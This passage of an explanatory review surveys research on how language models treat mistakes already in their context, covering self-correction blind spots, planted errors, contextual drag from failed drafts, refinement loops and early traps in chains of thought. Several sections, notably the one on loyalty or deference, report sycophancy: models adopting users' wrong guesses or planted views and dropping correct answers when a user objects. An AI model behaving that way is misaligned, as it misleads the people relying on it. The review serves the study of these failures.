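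Loci can't yet be used on most of the tasks that Laban and colleagues studied, because nobody can list every Python function that a user might want. It also assumes that the user's goal never changes, and its advantage shrinks when lost information is easy to recover. In dialogues about tasks such as finding a cheap hotel in a certain area, where the assistant could ask directly for any missing requirement, Loci needed 2.6 further interactions, compared with 3.2 for restarting.

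## Whether it matters that the mistake is the model's own

Llama had trouble finding its own misreadings in Twenty Questions, but this does not show whether it matters that they were its own. An experimenter can test that by keeping a mistake the same and changing who appears to have made it. The labelling bug in the LessWrong test of GPT-3.5 did this by accident, and the wrong answers did far more harm once they were labelled as the model's own.

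### Showing a model its first answer, or hiding it

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) put 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities to Google's Gemma 3 12B, such as whether Ban Pa Sak's latitude is 16.8 or 25.3. They estimated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers, adjusted to match how often it was right.

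A second prompt then asked for a final answer. It either repeated the model's first answer or put "xx" in its place. It also reported advice from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blanked out too. (The adviser did not exist, and the researchers chose its answers to suit each condition.)

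Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. With the advice blanked out, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Judging by the averages, it changed about 12% of the hidden ones, because the researchers sampled its answers at temperature 1 and its confidence in some of them was low.

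Simple copying doesn't explain this. In an easier task, Gemma had to pick the even number from a pair, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these planted answers and 8.8% of its own. The effect also doesn't come just from the model favoring text in its context over facts it has to recall, because it was about as large when the cities were fictional and the prompt listed all their latitudes.

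Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence with that of an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 80% sure of option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks a. Confidence in b should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so the model should keep its answer. If the advice is blank, confidence should stay at 0.8 whether or not the first answer is visible, since the model's own answer tells it nothing new.

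With the answer hidden and no advice, Gemma's confidence matched the ideal almost exactly. Seeing its answer made it overconfident by 0.21 on average. Opposing advice made it underconfident, and when the first answer was hidden, moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In the example above, a drop that large would take confidence in b to about 0.37 and change the answer. Even when Gemma was told that the adviser was right only half the time, which makes the advice worthless, it usually switched answers if its first confidence had been below 0.77. Advice that agreed with its answer moved its confidence by about the right amount.

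When Gemma's answer was visible to it and the advice opposed that answer, the two biases partly cancelled out, leaving it overconfident by only 0.09. The balance was different in GPT-4o, which without advice changed 0.7% of its answers when they were visible and 35.2% when they were hidden. With opposing advice, it changed 83.8% of its visible answers, almost as many as its hidden ones. The thinking model o1-preview was more like Gemma. With opposing advice, it changed 36.2% of its answers when they were visible and 81.8% when they were hidden.

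To test whether authorship mattered, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma changing 33.2% of the answers when it could see them and 31.3% when it could not.

This is backwards, since only a different model's answer would be new evidence. However, the prompt included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown and no such warning about Gemma's own answer, which may explain some of the difference. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) similarly found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

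### The same error in the question or in the reply

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, moved an error from the user's message to the model's reply without changing its wording. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the error is "The answer is 3." The model corrected the error when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there.

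Tsui ran the test on 14 open non-thinking models, using three sets of problems. The first had trivial questions like this one, the second had school word problems with a mistake GPT-4.1 had written into the solution, and the third had mathematics problems with mistakes a model had really made. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models eventually reached the right answer.

| Problems | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
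|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Word problems | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Real model errors | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A blind spot of 0% means the model does equally well in both cases, and 100% means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

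Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the average gap by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct most of these errors, but something about the position of the error kept them from doing so. Because every problem contained an error, these tests don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Moving the error from the model's reply to the user's message changes more than who appears to have written it. A user's message containing a question and a wrong answer invites a response, so the model has to start a new reply. When the wrong answer is in the model's own reply, that reply already looks complete, and the most natural next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this difference from the effect of apparent authorship. The training data are consistent with either explanation. In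 the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui checked, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two collections of reasoning written by thinking models, it contained 30 and 170 such words.

Thinking models showed little or no blind spot, and a small amount of similar training reduced it in an ordinary model. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning like that of thinking models, very few of them mathematical. The model's accuracy on word problems rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was the user's. The blind spot therefore shrank partly because the model got worse at handling users' errors.

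Tsui also measured how the internal activity of two small models differed between their own errors and a user's, then shifted it towards the pattern for a user's error without changing the text. On word problems, this raised Llama's accuracy after its own error from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity towards the pattern for a user's error, so it must help in some other way.

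All these errors were planted. Tsui also tested mistakes that three models of seven to eight billion parameters had made in their own answers and left uncorrected. When shown these mistakes as a user's work, the same models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, depending on the model and the source of the errors. They probably missed most of the rest because they couldn't solve the problems, although deference to the user may also have contributed. So 64.5% is not an estimate of how many everyday errors a model would correct if they came from someone else.

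### Mistakes from the assistant and from the user

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) had models answer in a new turn, whether the earlier wrong answer came from the assistant or the user. In one version, the conversation already contained a wrong answer from the assistant, and the user asked the same question again. In the other, the user asked once and added a wrong answer, introduced by "I think the correct answer is". The researchers compared both versions with a clean start, testing GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open models of two to nine billion parameters.

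In the three large models, the assistant's errors cut accuracy, relative to the original score, by an average of 36% in coding and 37% in spatial reasoning. The user's errors cut it by 45% and 39%. The drops varied widely between models. On the spatial problems, GPT-4.1 fell from 45.6% to 16.6% after the assistant's errors and to 17.9% after the user's. Sonnet fell only from 84.6% to 79.3% after the assistant's errors and to 68.6% after the user's.

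For each model, Nam and colleagues based the coding figures on 50 problems that the model had failed on its first attempt. The results therefore concern problems that are difficult for the model, and they can't be used to compare models.

None of the planted mistakes came from the conversation. For coding and spatial reasoning, the researchers normally used the wrong answer the model gave most often in separate attempts, so the mistake was at least typical of that model. On multiple-choice tests, they picked a wrong option at random, and the models often repeated even these mistakes. After ten planted assistant answers to graduate-level science questions, between 75% and 99% of the seven small models' errors matched the planted option. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third would have matched.

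The large models' conversations also contained unequal numbers of mistakes. The assistant made the mistake five times in coding and twice in spatial reasoning, while the user made it only once. Three of the small models allow a fairer comparison, and the table gives their average scores on six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | No mistake | One by the assistant | Five by the assistant | One by the user |
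|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 49.3 | 50.0 |

One mistake by the user did more damage than one by the assistant in all three models, and in Qwen2.5-3B it did more damage than five by the assistant. But on the graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B did worse after the assistant's mistake (22.2%) than after the user's (36.4%). The wording of the two versions may also matter, because a user who asks the same question again may seem dissatisfied with the first answer, prompting the model to give a different one.

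On matters of opinion, the models seemed to be influenced more by what the assistant had apparently said than by what the user had. Nam and colleagues asked the three large models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. They then planted the view that each model usually rejected. The models adopted that view in 28% of replies when the assistant appeared to have stated it, and in 18% when the user appeared to have stated it. Without a planted view, fewer than 5% of replies went against the model's usual answer.

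Here too, the assistant had spoken twice and the user once, so the ten-point gap may come from repetition. The result does show that a model can agree with a view it has never expressed, and usually rejects, because the conversation attributes that view to it.

### Training on planted mistakes

Nam and colleagues tried to make three small models resist bad contexts by using reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. They planted wrong answers in the prompts and rewarded correct final answers. Compared with the same training without planted mistakes, this raised scores by an average of 43% when the test prompts contained the assistant's mistakes and 60% when they contained the user's. For example, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 62.7 instead of 46.3 on social reasoning after three assistant mistakes. Qwen3-4B did not improve on the tests of knowledge and logic, where it scored 58.4 instead of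 58.6.

The models may have learned a shortcut, because the answer planted in the test prompts was always wrong. After this training, Gemma 2 2B scored 33.8% on the graduate-level science questions when the assistant had given a wrong option three times, but 14.1% on its first attempt with nothing planted. A model that ruled out the planted option and guessed among the other three would score 33.3%. Gemma may therefore have learned, at least in part, to avoid whatever answer the context suggested, which would make it less accurate when the earlier answer was right.

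The benefit mostly did not carry over to live conversations, in which the models made their own mistakes and tried again without feedback. On their third attempt at the science questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 41.9% with the new training and 40.9% with ordinary training, and Qwen3-4B scored 54.0% and 53.0%. The test has 198 questions, so each of these one-point differences is about two questions. Gemma did gain, scoring 34.9% against 26.8%, but it had started lower on the first attempt. On a test of social situations, the differences were two points or less.

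Nam and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two problems. A planted mistake can stop a model from giving an answer it would otherwise have found, and training can restore that answer. A model's real mistakes tend to occur on questions it can't answer, and ignoring the old attempt doesn't make it able to answer them. Tsui's models caught few of their real errors even when a user seemed to have made them, which is consistent with this explanation.

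### Loyalty or deference

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. It can look the same as a model sticking to its own earlier answer, since in both cases the model repeats a mistake it could have avoided. In simulated medical consultations where the models had given no earlier answer, *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that, across six older models, between 47% and 81% of wrong diagnoses matched the patient's wrong guess, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

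Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy can't account for their results. They say a sycophantic model should give too much weight to both agreement and disagreement, but Gemma overreacted only to disagreement. This is debatable, since a model that already agrees has nothing to concede. Their stronger argument is that sycophancy doesn't explain why a model would grow more confident when it sees its own answer and nobody has commented on it.

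Gemma held on to its own earlier answer but ignored the same kind of answer when it was attributed to another model of unknown accuracy. So apparent authorship has some effect, and deference to anything in the context doesn't fit the evidence either. But in the small models that Nam and colleagues tested with one mistake each, a user's suggestion had more influence on average than the assistant's earlier answer.

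That seems to contradict Tsui, whose models corrected users' errors far more often than their own. The most likely reason is that Nam and colleagues always gave the model a new turn, whereas Tsui's models had to continue a reply that already contained the error. If so, much of the blind spot comes from being partway through a reply, and less from the error being the model's own. An experiment could test this by putting the model's error in an earlier turn and having the user ask neutrally whether the answer is right.

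Tsui's setup is closer to snowballing, because a model that writes "No" and then invents a factor is also continuing its own reply. The preference that Kumaran and colleagues measured matters more in long conversations, where the model starts a new turn with its earlier answers still in context. In those conversations, the model's deference to the user competes with that preference, and a user who objects can overturn a right answer as well as a wrong one.

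## Reasoning models shown a failed solution

Long reasoning does not always protect a model from mistakes in its context. Thinking models showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and wrong earlier totals did not affect them in the running sum. But when Cheng and colleagues gave thinking models a hard problem together with a failed attempt at it, most did worse than from a clean start, even though the prompt told them to check the attempt first. The researchers call this pull towards errors like those already in the context *contextual drag*.

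The experiments covered eight open models and three commercial ones (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro). The eight tasks were the 2024 and 2025 rounds of two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, reasoning about code, and a number puzzle. The commercial models were run only on the competitions, to save money. Each model answered each problem 16 times from a clean start, with one wrong draft, and with two. When there was a draft, the prompt included instructions to go through it step by step, stop at the first fatal error, declare the draft correct or incorrect, and then write a solution, reusing any sound ideas from the draft if useful.

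### Whose drafts, and which problems

The drafts usually came from other models. For each task, Cheng and colleagues took them from the three open models that scored best from a clean start. On AIME 2025, these were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and two Nemotron models from Nvidia, so GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B were never shown their own mistakes. The test measures the effect of a failed solution by any author, not a model's tendency to stick to its own output. The draft was also part of the user's message, where the models Tsui tested had corrected errors most often.

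Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which those three models had given at least two right and two wrong answers. That left 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, 13 from AIME 2025, 16 from HMMT 2024 and 21 from HMMT 2025. The other sets had 132 science questions and 653 puzzles. The filter removed problems that strong models almost always solve, so the average loss over a whole test would probably be smaller than these figures suggest.

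| Model | AIME 2025, clean start | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Science, clean start | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 |
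| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 |

Cheng and colleagues sum up the losses as 10 to 20%, which fits most of the open models but not the best commercial ones. With one draft, Gemini 3 Pro scored exactly what it had scored without one on AIME 2024 (98.8%) and HMMT 2025 (99.4%), and it lost three or four points on the other two competitions. GPT-5 lost about six points on each of the 2025 competitions and hardly changed on the 2024 ones. Its fall on AIME 2025 amounts to 12 answers out of 208. Since each problem contributes 16 answers, a single problem could account for all of it. (The paper prints the same three AIME 2025 scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro as for Gemini 3 Pro, which may be a copying error.)

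The open models' losses are too large and consistent to dismiss that way. The science questions have four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 13.2% when given two wrong drafts, which suggests it often adopted an answer from one of them.

The instruction to check the draft seems to have made things worse for GPT-OSS-20B. Over the four competitions, the model averaged 51% from a clean start and 18% with a wrong draft to check. When Cheng and colleagues left the draft in but removed the instruction, it averaged 40%. So about two thirds of the largest loss in the study appeared only when the prompt told the model to check the draft. With a correct draft to check, the model averaged 73%, so the instruction isn't harmful in itself. A likely explanation is that the model approved many wrong drafts and then kept their answers.

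Without the instruction, the other open models gained little or nothing on the competitions, and the Nemotron and Qwen3 models lost another 8 to 12 points on the science questions.

### The shape of the old answer

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to see what models take from a failed draft. The player gets four whole numbers between 1 and 13 and has to make 24 with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where the branches meet. *Tree edit distance* is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into another.

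Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the draft is 4 × 8 − 6 + 2, which makes 28. Here are the trees for that draft and for two correct solutions, 4 × 8 − 6 − 2 and (8 × 6) ÷ (4 − 2):

```
wrong draft          first solution       second solution

      +                    −                     ÷
     / \                  / \                  /   \
    −   2                −   2                ×     −
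   / \                  / \                  / \   / \
  ×   6                ×   6                8   6 4   2
 / \                  / \
4   8                4   8
```

Relabelling the top node turns the draft into the first solution, so the distance is 1. The second solution is 6 changes away.

Models gave answers closer to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not, even after Cheng and colleagues deleted the sentence that allowed models to reuse sound ideas. The draft therefore shaped the answers, but being close to it is not a fault in itself, as the first solution above shows, and repairing a near miss can be a good strategy. Only the accuracy figures show harm. Accuracy on this puzzle also fell when models saw wrong drafts, for example from 78% to 43% for Qwen3-32B with one draft.

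### When the model knows the draft is wrong

A model that fails to spot the error in a draft will repeat it. If that were the only problem, telling the model that the draft is wrong should fix it. Cheng and colleagues tried this with a prompt that called the draft "INCORRECT" several times and warned against copying its answer. They also searched the original runs for answers in which the model had itself declared the draft incorrect. The table gives averages over the four competitions for the six models in both comparisons.

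| Model | Clean start | Wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 76 | 62 | 71 | 81 |
| Nemotron-7B | 62 | 49 | 55 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 47 | 31 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 36 | 44 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 | 19 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 27 | 33 | 45 |

The label recovered about half or more of the loss, but not all of it, for the Nemotron and Qwen3 models. It barely helped GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with it, for reasons that are unclear. On the general-knowledge questions, five of the six models scored higher with a labelled draft than with no draft. Those questions are multiple choice, so the label rules out one option.

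The last column, which shows an apparent full recovery for every model except GPT-OSS-20B, overstates how well the models recover. A model is more likely to spot the error in a draft when it understands the problem, so these answers lean towards problems that the model can solve anyway. Despite this bias, four of the six models still scored 9 to 20 points below their clean-start level on the science questions after correctly rejecting the draft, even though they had eliminated a wrong option. In the Game of 24, answers generally stayed closer to the draft even after the model had rejected it.

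Failing to notice the error explains a good part of contextual drag, but not all of it, because a model can correctly reject a solution and still produce one that resembles it.

A model's own failed attempt has a similar effect. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, had small coding models retry failed programming tasks up to eight times. Some retries gave the model only the original question, while others also included its failed program and a notice that it was wrong. Models shown their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when given only the question. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B eventually solved 68.8% of the tasks when shown its failed program and 74.9% when not. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were statistically tied. Adding the details of the failed test made no measurable difference.

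Two solved examples from other tasks did no measurable harm either, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the result. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) similarly reports that small agents tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed, and traces this to the text of the failed call, not to the error message.

### Refining an answer over and over

Many systems ask a model to improve its own answer repeatedly. When Cheng and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy gradually fell. Its accuracy rose steadily when they instead sampled separate answers and took the most common one.

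In this loop, the draft is sometimes right, so a good account has to include what the model does with right drafts too. Let *f* be the chance that one round fixes a wrong answer and *b* the chance that it breaks a right one. If the current accuracy is *a*, the next round gives

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

and repeated rounds move accuracy towards f/(f + b). On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B was right 18.8% of the time after a wrong draft and 73.6% after a right one. Taking those as its rates gives f = 0.188 and b = 0.264. Starting from 51.9%, accuracy should fall to about 47% after one round and settle near 42%. The drafts in that test came from other models and the rates won't be the same for every problem, but the other three competitions also predict a fall, of about 9 to 12 points. A model that rescues few wrong answers can lose ground even when right drafts help it.

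The formula also allows improvement, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Self-Consistency*. Over ten rounds, Qwen3-4B rose from 53.8% to 63.6% on the 2026 AIME and HMMT. They described the old solution to the model as "a previous attempt", without hinting whether it was right, and asked it to solve the problem independently. When they told it to check and correct the attempt instead, it reached only 60.4%. It fixed 2.1% of wrong answers per round with that instruction and 3.8% with the neutral wording.

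Their results still contain something like contextual drag. When they replaced the old attempt with the solution to an unrelated problem, Qwen3-4B fixed 14.4% of its wrong answers per round, far more than the 3.8% it fixed with its own attempt in view. But it also broke 13.8% of its right answers, compared with 2.0%. The old attempt held the model to its errors and to its correct work alike, and the second effect was worth more. (The gap in fixes is partly a matter of which problems are left. After several rounds of successful refinement, the answers that are still wrong belong mostly to the hardest ones.)

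A model that keeps most of what it sees will eventually stop changing its answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *attractor* for a set of answers that a refinement process rarely leaves. Across three refinement methods, three open models and three sets of problems, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor by the fourth step. Getting stuck is desirable when the attractor contains the right answer, as some do. Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question and estimated that at least 7.7% of attractors kept a model on wrong answers when it could have reached a right one. Switching repeatedly between two different models reduced the share of runs that got stuck by an average of 21.2 percentage points, presumably because one model may change an answer that the other would keep.

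These later experiments all used open models, most of them small, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, and stronger models may lose even less. But at least one large model was still affected by mid-2026, since planted mistakes also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores in the experiments by Nam and colleagues.

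### Cleaning the draft

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of rewriting the context before the model solves the problem. In the first, the model revises the draft and then solves the problem with the revised version in view. In the second, the model writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, picks out the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the strategy, and then sees only those steps. The final prompt did not ask for a check in either case, so the fair comparison is with a draft that the model did not have to check. These are the scores on the science questions:

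| Model | Clean start | Wrong draft, no check | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2 | 38.2 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 18.8 | 25.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |

Revising recovered less than half of the loss, probably because the model has to read the whole draft to revise it. Filtering brought every model within four points of its clean-start score or above it, but worked less well on other kinds of questions. On the code questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62.9% with filtered drafts and 75.8% from a clean start. On general knowledge, it scored 39.1% with filtered drafts and 70.6% from a clean start.

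Even when filtering succeeds, the model mostly does no better than it would have with no draft, and filtering takes three steps. Anyone who knows that a draft is wrong can get the same result with less work by deleting it. Filtering makes more sense when the draft might contain something the model could not find by itself.

The other remedy was to train GPT-OSS-20B to start over after a wrong draft. Cheng and colleagues built 80,000 examples of reasoning, half with a wrong draft and half with a right one. Each wrong draft was followed by a rejection and a correct solution that the model had written without seeing any draft. Each right draft was followed by an approval and the draft's own answer.

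| Competition | Clean start | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after | Right draft, before | Right draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

The training helped a lot on AIME 2024, a set of ten problems, but only a little on the other three sets. The trained model also lost most of the benefit of a right draft, even though half of the training examples taught it to reuse one. If half of all drafts were right, it would do about as well as before on AIME 2024 and 10 or 11 points worse on each of the other sets. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward only for a correct final answer, raised scores after a wrong draft by 2 to 5 points.

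### Why thinking helped with the running sum

A single wrong draft lowered the Qwen3 models' scores on the competitions by about 15 points. But in the test by Sinha and colleagues, wrong earlier totals did not hurt thinking models from the same family. The difference must therefore come mainly from the tasks.

In the running-sum task, the models did not refer to their earlier answers when reasoning. But Cheng and colleagues told their models to study the failed solution before doing anything else, so those models couldn't protect themselves by ignoring it.

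Removing the instruction to check barely changed the Qwen3 models' competition scores, so that instruction can't be the whole explanation. But the prompt still asked the model to adopt the draft if it was right and replace it if it was wrong, which made the draft hard to ignore. Wu and colleagues asked for an independent solution, which is closer to the conditions of the running sum, and a small Qwen3 model improved with that prompt.

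The old answers also differed in content, since a wrong total is only a number, while a failed solution includes an argument that may be plausible for most of its length. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen3-4B only the final answer of its previous attempt, it corrected 7.0% of its wrong answers per round, nearly twice as many as when they showed it the full solution. But it also changed twice as many right answers to wrong ones.

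Starting again works much better for escaping an old mistake when the model can do the task, as it usually could in the running sum. On the competition problems, Qwen3-32B was right only about half the time from a clean start, so it often had no better solution to compare with the failed one it was shown.

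## Early wrong turns inside a chain of thought

Cheng and colleagues showed their models complete failed solutions, most of which came from other models. A model can also go wrong partway through its own chain of thought, and then it has to detect the mistake while still building on it.

Before thinking models existed, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, planted mistakes to find out whether models use their written reasoning. They took a large model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, replaced one sentence with a faulty version, and let the model continue from there. One question asked what percentage of a population owns at least four TVs, if 30% own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. The planted mistake changed the 24% to 20%, and the model then calculated 6%. That was not one of the options,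 so the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

Mistakes planted in the model's chain of thought changed its final answer about half the time on algebra problems and about 7% of the time on easy science questions. The model got 96% of the science questions right without any reasoning, so it may have ignored the faulty reasoning rather than corrected it.

### Traps in wrong solutions

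Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, studied mistakes that models had made by themselves. They had four open models each write one solution to each of 1,500 mathematics problems, leaving out problems that all four could solve. They define a *trap* as the earliest step where a false assumption, an unjustified leap or a bad simplification severely restricts the reasoning that follows, and they don't count minor arithmetic slips. In one geometry problem, a model wrongly assumed that the corners of a polygon all lay on a circle.

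Another model, GLM-4.7, located the traps with access to the correct answer. Two people checked 100 of its labels, with 93% agreement. GLM-4.7 found a trap in 89% of a sample of 484 wrong solutions. The rate ranged from 80% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

Every wrong solution contains an error, and GLM-4.7 had the information that these solutions were wrong. The 89% is therefore mainly evidence that false assumptions and leaps cause more failures than slips do, and it doesn't measure how hard a trap is to escape.

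Chen and colleagues tested that by cutting solutions off at different points and having the model write new continuations. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Cut before the trap | Cut where the model later questioned its work | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
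| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Leaving the trap in the context lowered the success rate by a third to three fifths, even when the model restarted from a point where it had begun expressing doubt about the trap. This resembles contextual drag. But more than 80% of the continuations failed even with the trap removed, either because the problem was too hard for the model or because it fell into a similar trap again.

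About 44% of the traps came in the first fifth of a solution. Early traps were easier to escape than late ones. When the model continued from a point after the trap, it succeeded 16% to 20% of the time if the trap was in the first fifth and 10% to 11% if it was in the last fifth. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early trap leaves the model more room to reconsider.

They then built a restart method. A small trained model reads the chain of thought and predicts where the trap is and how likely the solver is to recover. If the predicted chance of recovery is at least 60%, the program leaves the solution alone. Otherwise, it deletes everything from the predicted trap onwards and has the solver continue from there. If the chance is 10% or less, it also raises the temperature or adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

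This raised the 8B model's average score on five tests from 64.5 to 69.1. The 4B and 20B models gained less than two points each, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 80.6 to 79.2. The restarts used 31% more tokens than the original solutions.

The predictor found the exact location of the trap only 29% of the time, so some of the benefit may come simply from restarting. On the four tests that allow a comparison, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 71.5 without restarts, between 72.6 and 73.1 with restarts from a fixed point, and 73.9 with the full method. Fixed restarts brought no real gain for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so the prediction mattered more for that model. Restarting GPT-OSS-20B at every predicted trap, regardless of how likely the model was to recover, lowered its average to 69.1, probably because many of the deleted passages were leading to right answers.

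### How the errors start

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied the point where a solution goes wrong. They used solutions to competition problems from a very small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Gemini 3 Pro labelled each step, and people checked the labels. A step counted as invalid if it introduced an error that kept the model from reaching the right answer.

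More than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid steps came in the first 30% of a solution. This may be partly because wrong solutions run longer. A mistake at step 20 comes 40% of the way through a 50-step solution, but only 20% of the way through a 100-step one. In two models that don't write long chains of thought, *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) found that right and wrong solutions began alike and diverged mainly in later steps.

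Zhu and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty by its *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If two possible next tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is about 0.47 bits. Entropy rose sharply at the steps where errors began, and on average it was higher in invalid steps than in valid ones. So the model often went wrong when it had several plausible continuations. Entropy can also rise at a harmless choice, such as one between two good methods, so a spike alone doesn't identify an error.

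The researchers next returned to the last valid step of each failed solution and had the model continue from there several times. In just over 20% of the failed solutions, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. The success rate per continuation must have been lower, since only one of the several attempts had to succeed. Most of the failed solutions stayed wrong even with the error removed, though more attempts or a stronger model might have recovered more of them.

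The proposed remedy, GUARD, intervenes when entropy spikes. It tries three short continuations, one starting with "Wait," and another with "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. Near the length limit, it also ends the chain of thought if the model is about to write "Wait". GUARD raised a 7B model's average score from 51.3 to 59.8, but only to 53.0 without the rule about ending the chain. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from making the model finish in time.

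Zhu and colleagues use the term "epistemic spiral" for long reasoning that stays consistent with an early error. Yet in the three examples they print, the models start with correct work and then lose confidence in it. One model correctly calculated a wavelength of 4.49 cm, rejected it as impossibly long, and got about the same result when it recalculated. It kept looking for a mistake until it reached its length limit.

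### Continuing from a bad opening

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a bad start lowers a model's accuracy. The study used three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and tested each on ten AIME problems that it solved on some attempts but not others. For each problem, the model was given the first 15% of one of its own failed solutions and generated 16 continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than from a clean start for all three models.

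These openings do not necessarily contain errors. Luo and colleagues chose them because the solutions eventually failed, and some may only have started with an awkward method. Ten problems per model is also too few to compare the sizes closely.

The models could often recover with outside help. When parallel attempts at the same problem exchanged short summaries, the 14B model lost 7.8 points instead of 19.9. In one case, a model that continued from a bad opening on its own answered 80. Given the same opening and a summary from an attempt that had reached 480, it identified the conflict with its own work and switched to the correct answer, 480.

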